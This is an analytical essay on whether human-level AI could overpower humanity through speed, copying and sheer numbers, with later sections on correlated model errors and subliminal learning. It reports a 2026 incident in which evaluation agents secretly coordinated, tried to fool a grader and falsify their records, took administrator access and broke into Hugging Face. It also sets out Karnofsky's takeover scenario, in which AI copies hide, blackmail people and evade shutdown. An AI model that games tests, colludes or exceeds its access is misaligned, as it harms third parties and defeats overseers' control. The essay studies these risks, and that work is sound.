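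### Two failures that outran the people in charge

Under Amdahl's law, a fast machine helps most in a process that has no slow part. Electronic trading is close to such a process, and two events there have shown what fast machines can do with almost no intelligence.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, starts its account with a fund that set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded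 more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The reselling raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

The slide in the futures ended when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. By then the disorder had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US authorities also blamed a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, for placing deceptive orders that day, so the fund's program may have been only one of several causes.

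Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 had a simpler cause. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. When the market opened, an old function on the eighth server started up and kept sending orders to buy and sell without registering that it had already filled them. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

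People at Knight intervened but made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. Automated emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Neither system had goals or understood what it was doing, so the two cases show that speed alone can be dangerous, at least when people have given fast software direct control of something valuable. They also show that a simple defence can work. A five-second pause, set up in advance, did what no human could have reacted quickly enough to do. The harm was financial, and in the 2010 case mostly temporary. An AI with human-level intelligence might find a way around such a pause, which no trading program tried to do.

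### Exact copies that don't tire

Sotala puts the estimated cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and the child may need another decade before it can do skilled work. Copying a digital mind costs no more than the hardware to run the copy. The copy starts with everything the original knows, whereas a child, as Bostrom notes, starts with none of what its parents learned.

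Copying also gives an emulation a way around tiredness. Sotala describes a method from the researcher Carl Shulman in which technicians save a copy of the emulation when it is rested and motivated. When the running version begins to tire, they delete it and restart from the saved copy. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,900 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a mind that always worked would put in about 4.6 times as many. But the restarted copy lacks whatever the tired one learned that day, so the method suits answering telephones better than a year-long investigation. Sotala also suggests editing out the neural effects of fatigue, which would avoid this memory loss but require a much better understanding of the brain.

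Language models don't get tired, but METR has found a similar problem: their success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model left to work all night can spend hours building on an early mistake.

Exact copying also helps the people who control a digital mind. They can test one copy before trusting another, restore an earlier version, or stop every instance on their own machines. The emulated accountant would be faster than the original and could exist in many copies, but she would depend entirely on whoever owned the computer. Her hardware would give her an advantage over other people only while she, or someone who shared her aims, controlled it.

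### Pooled learning and "mortal computation"

In digital computers, the software is separate from the hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that this makes a model immortal, because the same weights can run on another machine when the first one breaks. He considers the ability to share knowledge the most important difference between computers and brains.

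Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation. Engineers could build very low-power analogue hardware and let it learn to exploit its own physical quirks, somewhat as a brain does. The learned connections would be useful only in that device, so the knowledge would be lost when the device failed. A younger device could learn from an older one by imitating its outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

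Digital copies can skip the imitation. Suppose that $N$ copies of a model start with identical weights $\theta$ and each studies different data. Copy $i$ works out the change $\Delta_i$ that would improve its own performance. Every copy then makes the average change:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

All the copies now benefit from all the data, though each saw only a small part. This works because each weight plays the same role in every copy, so an adjustment that one copy calculated also applies to the others. The connections in two people's brains don't correspond in this way.

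Hinton told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that if the copies have a trillion connections, they share on the order of a trillion bits in each exchange, in a passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence between people carries about 100 bits, according to an unofficial summary of one of his lectures on the site Stellar Moments. One exchange between copies therefore carries as much information as about 10 billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,900 years to say at ten sentences a minute without a break.

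The comparison overstates the gap in useful knowledge. Engineers can compress such updates heavily without much loss, so a trillion bits contain far less than a trillion bits of separate facts. A sentence can also convey much more than its length suggests to someone who already knows the subject, as when "The patient is allergic to penicillin" changes a doctor's plan. The models also need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go quickly only because its hardware let it play millions of practice games.

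A different objection comes from OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean opinion piece whose title asks whether AI copies really learn and share instantly. Hinton has said that AI copies share knowledge as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them learned. But the models that the public uses don't learn this way during conversations. Their weights stay fixed until the company trains a new version, and what looks like learning is usually saved text that the software gives back to the model. The article adds that small differences in rounding and timing keep copies on different machines from giving exactly the same results, and that one copy's experience might push a weight up while another's pushes it down.

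The point about fixed weights is correct and important. If one instance of a current model discovers a way into a bank's network, the others can learn of it only through text, much as a human colleague would, though faster. The remaining objections are weaker. Small rounding differences don't stop the copies from having the same weights, and averaging is a way to settle conflicts between updates. Developers already use averaging to train large models across thousands of chips, which is why Hinton can say that chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. So companies use pooled learning to make these systems, but so far the systems mostly don't learn this way after release. The hardware doesn't rule out frequent updates after release, so this limit could disappear.

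The emulated accountant wouldn't have this advantage, at least at first. Bostrom notes that exchanging memories directly requires a standard format, which the first emulations would lack. Pooled learning requires both a computer and a mind whose architecture makes averaging possible. Hinton expects efficient sharing to help make digital systems "much more intelligent than us", so he treats the hardware as a way to reach superintelligence rather than a substitute for it.

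### Energy, money and waiting

Hinton's contrast also explains the main disadvantage of digital hardware. Computers can run exact copies because manufacturers make every chip behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. The brain needs neither, but its knowledge is lost when it dies. MIRI, which otherwise considers computer hardware greatly superior, concedes that it is far less energy efficient than the brain.

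An emulation would need especially large amounts of hardware and electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A chip of the kind that runs large models does about $10^{15}$ simple operations a second and can draw 700 watts. At the bottom of the range that Sotala cites, emulating one accountant in real time would take a thousand such chips and 700 kilowatts, as much power as 35,000 brains use. Running her a thousand times faster would take a million chips and the output of a large power station. At the top of the range, running her even in real time would take ten billion chips.

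A model designed for chips is much more efficient than a brain emulation. If eight chips serve a hundred conversations at once, each conversation uses 56 watts, less than three human brains use, and produces text many times faster than a person can. So although brain emulation is the clearest way to think about the second premise, it is a poor guide to how much power an AI needs.

Hardware costs limit how many copies of a digital mind can run, as well as how fast they run. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Sotala cites, reasoned that owners would keep making copies until a copy no longer earned more than its hardware cost. But hardware prices have fallen for decades, and Sotala warns of a "hardware overhang". If the software for digital minds arrives late, cheap computers will already be plentiful, and the first such minds could have much more hardware than they need.

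Faster hardware doesn't shorten the time a project spends waiting for physical processes or other people. Amdahl's formula applies here too, with $f$ as the share of a project that consists of thinking and $n$ as the speed-up in thought. If a vaccine team spends half its time thinking and half waiting for cells to grow and volunteers to respond, a mind a million times faster would still need about half the original time. It could plan the experiments better and run more of them at once, but each would take as long as before. The same limit applies to a "speed explosion", in which fast digital researchers design faster computers for themselves. Sotala notes that the time needed to build the machines could stall this cycle.

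The second premise is therefore true, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the kind of work. A human-level AI would be overwhelmingly faster at trading shares or searching code for flaws, where nearly every step happens on a computer. It would be modestly faster at developing a vaccine, and hardly faster at all in a negotiation with someone who insists on a week to think it over. IEET's commentary makes a related point about the third premise, that an advantage matters to a doomsday argument only if it is the right kind. Speed at digital work gives an AI power most easily where people have already connected money, communications or machinery to a computer and let it act without waiting for them, as Knight Capital did.

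## Could many copies of a human-level AI overpower humanity?

Speed and exact copying make a human-level AI dangerous only if it can use them to gain power. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that it could. Earlier accounts of an AI takeover usually gave the machine what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to out-plan every human. Karnofsky instead assumed an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and argued that there could be so many copies of it that together they could defeat everyone else.

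Karnofsky set aside why AIs would want to overthrow humanity and asked who would win if people kept building AIs that coordinated to do it. A developer could run hundreds of millions of copies soon after training the first one. The copies could earn money by programming or trading and use it to rent hardware for more copies. They could also research ways to run the same mind on fewer chips. Once there were billions of copies, they would need a place where people couldn't switch them off, and from there they could build or seize enough military equipment to win.

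Karnofsky compares this population to people on another planet who are highly skilled, about as numerous as we are, multiplying fast, and trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them.

### How many copies could there be?

The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. The number of copies that the training computation could have run for a year is

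$$N = \frac{C}{r \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, $r$ is the number per second needed to run one copy, and $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ is the number of seconds in a year.

Karnofsky took his inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the brain. He assumed that human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes $10^{30}$ operations to train and needs $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 317 million years. It could instead run about 317 million copies for a year each, which is more than a thousand times the number of Google employees and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

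The same formula gives a smaller but still large number for a model of roughly present-day size. The right-hand column uses illustrative round numbers, not the specifications of any real model. They assume the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 200 billion operations, and that each copy produces 10 tokens a second.

| | Karnofsky's inputs | Illustration at present-day scale |
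|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | $10^{30}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Operations per second for one copy | $10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Copies that could run for a year | About 317 million | About 8 million |

The second result is forty times lower because training takes 2,000 times less computing, while running each copy takes only 50 times less. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, three times the speed of speech. An owner who wanted 60 tokens a second from each copy could run only 1.3 million copies. The true figure would probably be lower still, since chips tend to do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model.

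These results measure an amount of work more than a number of copies. If the training run lasted three months, the same machines could instead run 32 million copies at once for three months.

Far fewer copies have actually run at once. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Companies also need their chips for research and for training the next model, and they have no reason to run more copies than they can use.

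The same companion page argues that once an AI exists that could take over with a million copies, there will soon be a million copies of it. That seems plausible, since a million is only five times the page's guess for GPT-5. But while copying the weights takes minutes, building the chips to run the copies, or taking chips away from other work, can take much longer.

#### What if each copy is slow or expensive?

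The online essay *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that an escaped human-level AI could kill everyone if it could run many fast copies of itself. One reader replied that the copies would not necessarily be fast. Computers might reach human intelligence at a fiftieth of human speed and stay that slow for decades, and developers might spend enormous sums to train such a system long before it could run at a useful speed.

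If running a copy at human speed took fifty times the computing power Karnofsky assumed, his 317 million copies would fall to about 6 million. They could still do a great deal of work, but their number would no longer be comparable to the human population. This objection was stronger before language models existed. Current models already write faster than people, so an AI developed from them would probably not be fifty times slower than us, unless it needed very long hidden reasoning to reach human quality.

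Another objection is that a developer that has spent its whole budget on training can't afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would surely pay at least as much again once it had worked. Computing also gets cheaper, so another company could soon afford both the training and the copies. This is convincing, but it means that the copies would start out working for somebody. Investors would pay for millions of them only while they seemed to be doing what their owners wanted.

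### Do many ordinary minds add up to a brilliant one?

A chicken's brain running ten thousand times faster still couldn't do science, and wiring ten thousand chicken brains together probably wouldn't help either. Human-level minds start from a much better position, but extra speed and extra copies have similar limits for them. On most hard problems, one capable person with a hundred days would beat a hundred equally capable people with one day each, because later steps depend on earlier ones, which limits how much working in parallel can help (Amdahl's law).

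Numbers help most when many attempts can run side by side and a right answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%. Searching software for flaws is close to this ideal case, because a flaw either works or doesn't, and the first copy to find one can tell all the others.

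Copies of one model are not fully independent, though. If they share a misconception, a thousand attempts may be little better than one. Extra copies also help less when good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, as in the open-ended research where the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed. A group of copies may therefore be superhuman at some work and mediocre at the rest.

### The Hugging Face incident

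Until 2026, there was little evidence of what a large group of copies would do if it could organise itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

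*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service. The first message on the main board asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within five days there were more than 70,000 messages and files.

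About 95% of the agents in the later attack were instances of a single unreleased research model. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

#### Why they attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

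The agents began looking for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

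Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Some tried to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier version, and others tried to falsify their own records. Their search for clues about the grader led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack sped up on 11 July, after one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers and another shared it with the board. About 700 agents joined in, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as trying to help the other agents.

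According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these units to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the grader.

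#### How well they worked together

The agents divided up the work without any human telling them to. One acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to wait and gave them time to veto risky steps. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

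Some agents also risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others. An agent normally stops running when it hands in its answer, so it can't observe how the grader treats that answer. Several agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had stopped. One attempt revealed part of the command that started the grader, which no agent working alone could have learned this way. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

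This is direct evidence that running more agents can add to what a model can do. But many of the volunteers had little to lose. They thought seeing a flag too early had already spoiled their chances, and recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to give up its run only after judging that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

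The agents were also poorly organised in places. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. Others overwrote or duplicated each other's work, or announced patterns in system failures that soon turned out to be false. By the second day, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and agents began setting up separate mailboxes. A group of 8 million would face this problem on a far larger scale.

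The mistake about the grader is the clearest case of a shared misconception. More than a thousand agents had the chance to question it, and if one had raised a doubt at the right point, it could have saved them days of work. Wijk and colleagues admit they can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The incident is weaker evidence about how copies of an AI would behave in general. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It also found that the model had sometimes learned to use improvised channels during training, where doing so could earn a reward. So the cooperation didn't come automatically from identical weights. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to overpower anyone, and the harm they did was far short of a catastrophe.

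### Would copies stay on the same side?

Copies of a mind cooperate reliably only if they care about the same outcome, whichever of them brings it about. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that copies of one human mind might be extraordinarily good at coordinating because they would all have identical values, but copies with identical values can still want incompatible things. If a man who wants above all to be president is copied, two people want the same job.

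Each agent in the Hugging Face incident had its own task, so it had some reason to let others do the risky work. Yet Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, and most agents shared what they found even when it didn't help them. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so the cooperation extended beyond copies of one model. But both models came from the same company and faced similar tasks, whereas an AI working for a bank in Brazil would have less in common with one running a factory in Japan.

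A few agents hesitated. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. One refusal among hundreds of agents didn't stop the attack. But a rebellion needs secrecy as well as numbers, so a copy that warned the security team could do far more damage to it than one that only refused to take part.

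#### Humans would have AIs too

If many companies and governments have capable AI, the loyal systems might keep the disloyal ones in check. Karnofsky replies that this fails if the AIs have more in common with one another than with us and are willing to coordinate. He considers that at least reasonably likely if developers train them in very similar ways. But if the AIs don't unite, the defenders have the advantage in numbers that he emphasises, because an escaped model running on 1% of the world's AI chips would face systems running on the other 99%.

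He also considers a world in which people cautiously run very few human-level AIs. An escaped AI would then have little competition for computing power, and it could rent or break into servers to run more copies of itself. So the argument needs either broad cooperation among AIs or a great deal of hardware that nobody is using to defend themselves. Both are possible, but the calculation of how many copies could run doesn't account for these extra conditions.

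The incident provides some evidence about AI defenders. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, but the agents in the test ran without it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This is the company's own assessment, made after it knew what to look for.

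Wijk and colleagues relied on AI helpers too. They had six days at OpenAI and far too many records to read in that time, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. But the helpers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking description, one helper failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the helpers lying but could not rule it out, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. If AI helpers tend to adopt the point of view of AI attackers, they will be poor guards against them, even if they never join an attack.

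### Can't people just switch off the servers?

The AI copies would need computers to run on, and those computers would belong to someone. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he doesn't think it would stop them. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or break into their owner's systems and make it look as if they were doing their normal work. He expects them to wait, behaving well most of the time, until they had a place of their own that people couldn't easily find or would be afraid to attack.

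Hardware requirements limit how well such a group could hide. In the example used earlier to compare models with brains, eight chips served a hundred conversations at 56 watts each. At that rate, a million copies would need 80,000 chips and 56 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from the companies that supply chips and electricity. Ten thousand copies would need only 800 chips and about half a megawatt, so they could pass for an ordinary business customer. A group that size might do serious harm, but it would be far from outnumbering humanity. A larger group could hide best in the data centre where its owner already runs it.

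That is where the agents were in 2026. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but for weeks the right people didn't know that they needed to. The reports by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents that are using an internal service to exchange messages. They decide that the test need not stop. |
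| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service. OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator access, takes the service offline and replaces it, which erases the messages. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests. New agents set up another message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th. |
| 19 July | An alert about other suspicious activity prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
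| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack and stops the test. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports the research model's whole family shut down, then finds one more version and shuts that down too. |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The alert that started the investigation came eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's machines, which is a very long time for a group of fast agents.

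Switching off one group of agents also left behind things that helped later ones. The new agents rebuilt a message board within two days of the old one's removal, apparently in part because the research model had learned the habit in training. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. To stop such behaviour for good, a developer has to deal with the weights and anything the agents have stored, as well as the running instances.

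In other respects the incident supports those who think AI agents can be shut down. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and investigators could not establish why. The agents that stopped included all eleven that an analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The next day Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access, although it controlled none of the servers the agents were running on. OpenAI's own shutdown also worked once it had begun.

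Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. One reader objected that civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to unite against it. The reader added that humanity doesn't always cooperate when it has good reason to. OpenAI's slow response suggests a more ordinary problem than people choosing sides. The staff who saw the June alert judged that the test could continue.

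Shutdown is therefore a good defence against hostile AIs only if their owner knows they are hostile. Human-level AIs might be able to seem loyal for a long time, as human spies and embezzlers do. But to take over the world, millions of copies would have to keep up the pretence while they gathered weapons and allies, and keep human industry running for as long as they depended on it. Nothing in the incident comes close to that. There is good evidence that having many copies helps AIs gain access to computers and data, but little evidence that it helps them gain control over people and territory.

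### Is such a population already a superintelligence?

The reader who doubted that copies would be fast also objected that an AI is "literally a superintelligence" if it runs much faster than a person and exists in enough perfectly coordinated copies to match all of humanity. If so, Karnofsky has described a superintelligence and called it human-level, and he has not shown that a lesser system could defeat us.

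Whether this is right depends partly on which of Bostrom's definitions applies. His 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies, and a population of copies resembles a very large company in which no member can think of anything a capable person could not. But under his definition of collective superintelligence, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would probably qualify if they coordinated well. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board clearly would not qualify, and they still broke into a company.

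Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call the copies. The label doesn't settle whether they would win, because they would face the same problems of hardware, loyalty and secrecy under any name.

The choice of words affects what people watch for. Someone who expects superintelligence to be a single machine will test each new model by itself and relax if it performs like a competent professional. A safety policy based only on such tests would miss a collective superintelligence made of many copies of that model. The model's owner could create one without training anything new, by buying more chips and letting the copies talk to one another.

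## Does an architecture unlike the brain add a danger of its own?

The emulated accountant was a human mind on different hardware, whereas the next example changes only how the mind is organised. Suppose a hospital chain replaces a thousand pharmacists with a thousand instances of one AI, each working at a pharmacist's pace and making about as many mistakes.

The hospitals might still be less safe than before. Staff could misjudge the AI because they imagine it as a person. It could make mistakes that no pharmacist would, and make them in every hospital on the same day. It could also pursue something that nobody at the company wants. The evidence for these dangers varies widely in quality.

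### Reading an unfamiliar mind as a human one

Sotala argued that people understand other minds by analogy with their own, even after being told not to. He noted that the brain systems we use to model other people overlap with those we use to think about ourselves, but his main evidence was an experiment on ideas about God.

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, asked 18 students about God's powers, and 17 agreed that God can do many mental tasks at once. The students also heard eight short stories and then judged whether certain statements had been in them. In one story, a boy trapped in a river starts to pray while God is answering a prayer elsewhere, and "before long" God frees him. One test statement was that God had just finished answering the other prayer. The story doesn't include this, but a listener who imagines God doing one thing at a time might remember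 it that way. The students judged 86.2% of the statements about ordinary facts correctly, but only 38.8% of those in which God had human limits.

Barrett and Keil repeated the test with a computer. Another 15 students heard about Uncomp, a fictional machine whose sensors cover the whole earth and which can act in many places at once. All but one made no mistakes on a quiz about this description. Yet when Uncomp replaced God in the stories, they got only 49.1% of the statements about it right, and 81.5% of those about ordinary facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving around, which the description had ruled out.

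In a later version, new groups could see the stories while they answered and had no time limit. The table shows their accuracy on the statements about the main character divided by their accuracy on ordinary facts.

| Main character and preparation | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46% |
| God, with an instruction to imagine God as "radically different from a human" | 56% |
| God, with no special instruction | 62% |
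| God, after a survey about God's non-human properties | 77% |
| Three invented beings, with a written description to consult | 93% |

The instruction to think of God as radically different had no significant effect, so Sotala was right that a warning alone doesn't help. But he didn't mention that, for the invented beings, keeping an accurate description available nearly removed the error.

Westh (2011) argues in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* that the human limits came from the stories rather than the readers. The river story introduces the other prayer with the word "though", which makes sense only if answering one prayer would normally delay another, so a reader who infers that God had to finish the first prayer has understood the English correctly. Another weakness is that the correct answer to every statement about God was "no", so a habit of answering "yes" would look like a tendency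 to humanise. Barrett and Keil therefore had 13 more people retell four stories in their own words, and half of the 52 retellings added human limits. This makes a habit of saying "yes" an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't answer Westh's objection to the stories themselves.

For AI, the two explanations lead to much the same worry. People routinely say that a model "thinks", "wants" or "forgot" something, and this wording may be enough to make a reader imagine a human mind.

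*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers to its likely performance elsewhere. People's expectations followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities often didn't match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

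In an invented example, users see a weak model fail often, so they trust it with only 30 of their 100 tasks, and it gets 28 right. They then see a stronger model do some difficult chemistry, so they trust it with all 100, and it gets 88 right. The stronger model is far more useful, but its users now rely on 12 wrong answers instead of two.

Sotala expected AIs to find people equally puzzling at first. Language models seem to have an advantage because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while the hospital staff have read nothing comparable about the AI.

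### Mistakes that people don't make

The best-known strange failures come from image recognition. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such a network combines evidence from more than 100,000 numbers, so tiny changes that all favor the wrong answer can add up to a large change in the result. KataGo's defeat by rings of stones also depended on a difference that people barely notice.

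Human minds have odd faults too, such as the visual illusions that fool nearly everyone, but people have had centuries to learn where human judgement goes wrong. Hospitals design their checks accordingly. A second pharmacist rereads a prescription, for example, because tired people skip lines. That check may not catch the error when a machine reads every line but misinterprets one for a reason nobody has thought of.

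An unfamiliar architecture can also make a hospital safer. If the AI and a human pharmacist tend to make mistakes on different prescriptions, each can catch the other's errors. The hospital loses this benefit if it replaces all the pharmacists, and it then also risks all the AI's instances failing together.

### A thousand instances with one blind spot

Suppose each of $N$ pharmacists has a probability $p$ of misreading a new label. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two pharmacists' mistakes, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average number of mistakes is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance, a measure of how far the number tends to stray from the average, is

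$$Np(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If a thousand pharmacists each have a 1% chance of misreading a label, they will make ten mistakes on average. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and even 25 mistakes would be extremely unusual. If the mistakes are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that nobody misreads the label and a 1% chance that all thousand do, which makes the standard deviation about 100.

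An AI workforce could therefore match the human average and still occasionally cause a much larger disaster. Real instances would not always make the same mistakes at once, because they see different patients and the software usually picks words with some randomness. The danger comes more from copying than from an unfamiliar architecture, since a thousand emulations of one accountant would also share her blind spots.

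A hospital chain might try to solve this by buying AIs from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
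|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

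Wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, however, because some are more tempting than others. Two people who both fall for a trick question will often pick the same option. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models will do this most often. Kim and colleagues do cite one comparison with people, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

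Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and competent human recruiters would have rejected them too, so the model errors that Kim and colleagues measured can't explain the whole gap.

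Correlated errors also make the common practice of having one AI check another less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Buying from several suppliers still helps, but less than it would if their models' errors were independent.

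### Traits that spread through meaningless numbers

Developers often train one model, the "student", to imitate the output of another, the "teacher". Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning. The closest human equivalent would be copying out lists of random numbers written by a colleague who loves owls, and coming to love owls as a result.

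Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with models of 4 to 8 billion weights in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, actor or politician and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output and trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student started with the same weights as the teacher but never saw the instruction. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction.

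In one test with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%. Qwen normally declines to discuss politicians 20 to 25% of the time, but did so less often after this training. A simple statistical classifier could hardly tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, so someone inspecting the training data might find nothing wrong.

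The effect was uneven. Preferences for politicians spread more strongly than preferences for animals, and both spread better through numbers than through chess moves. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. The Ministral model showed almost no effect.

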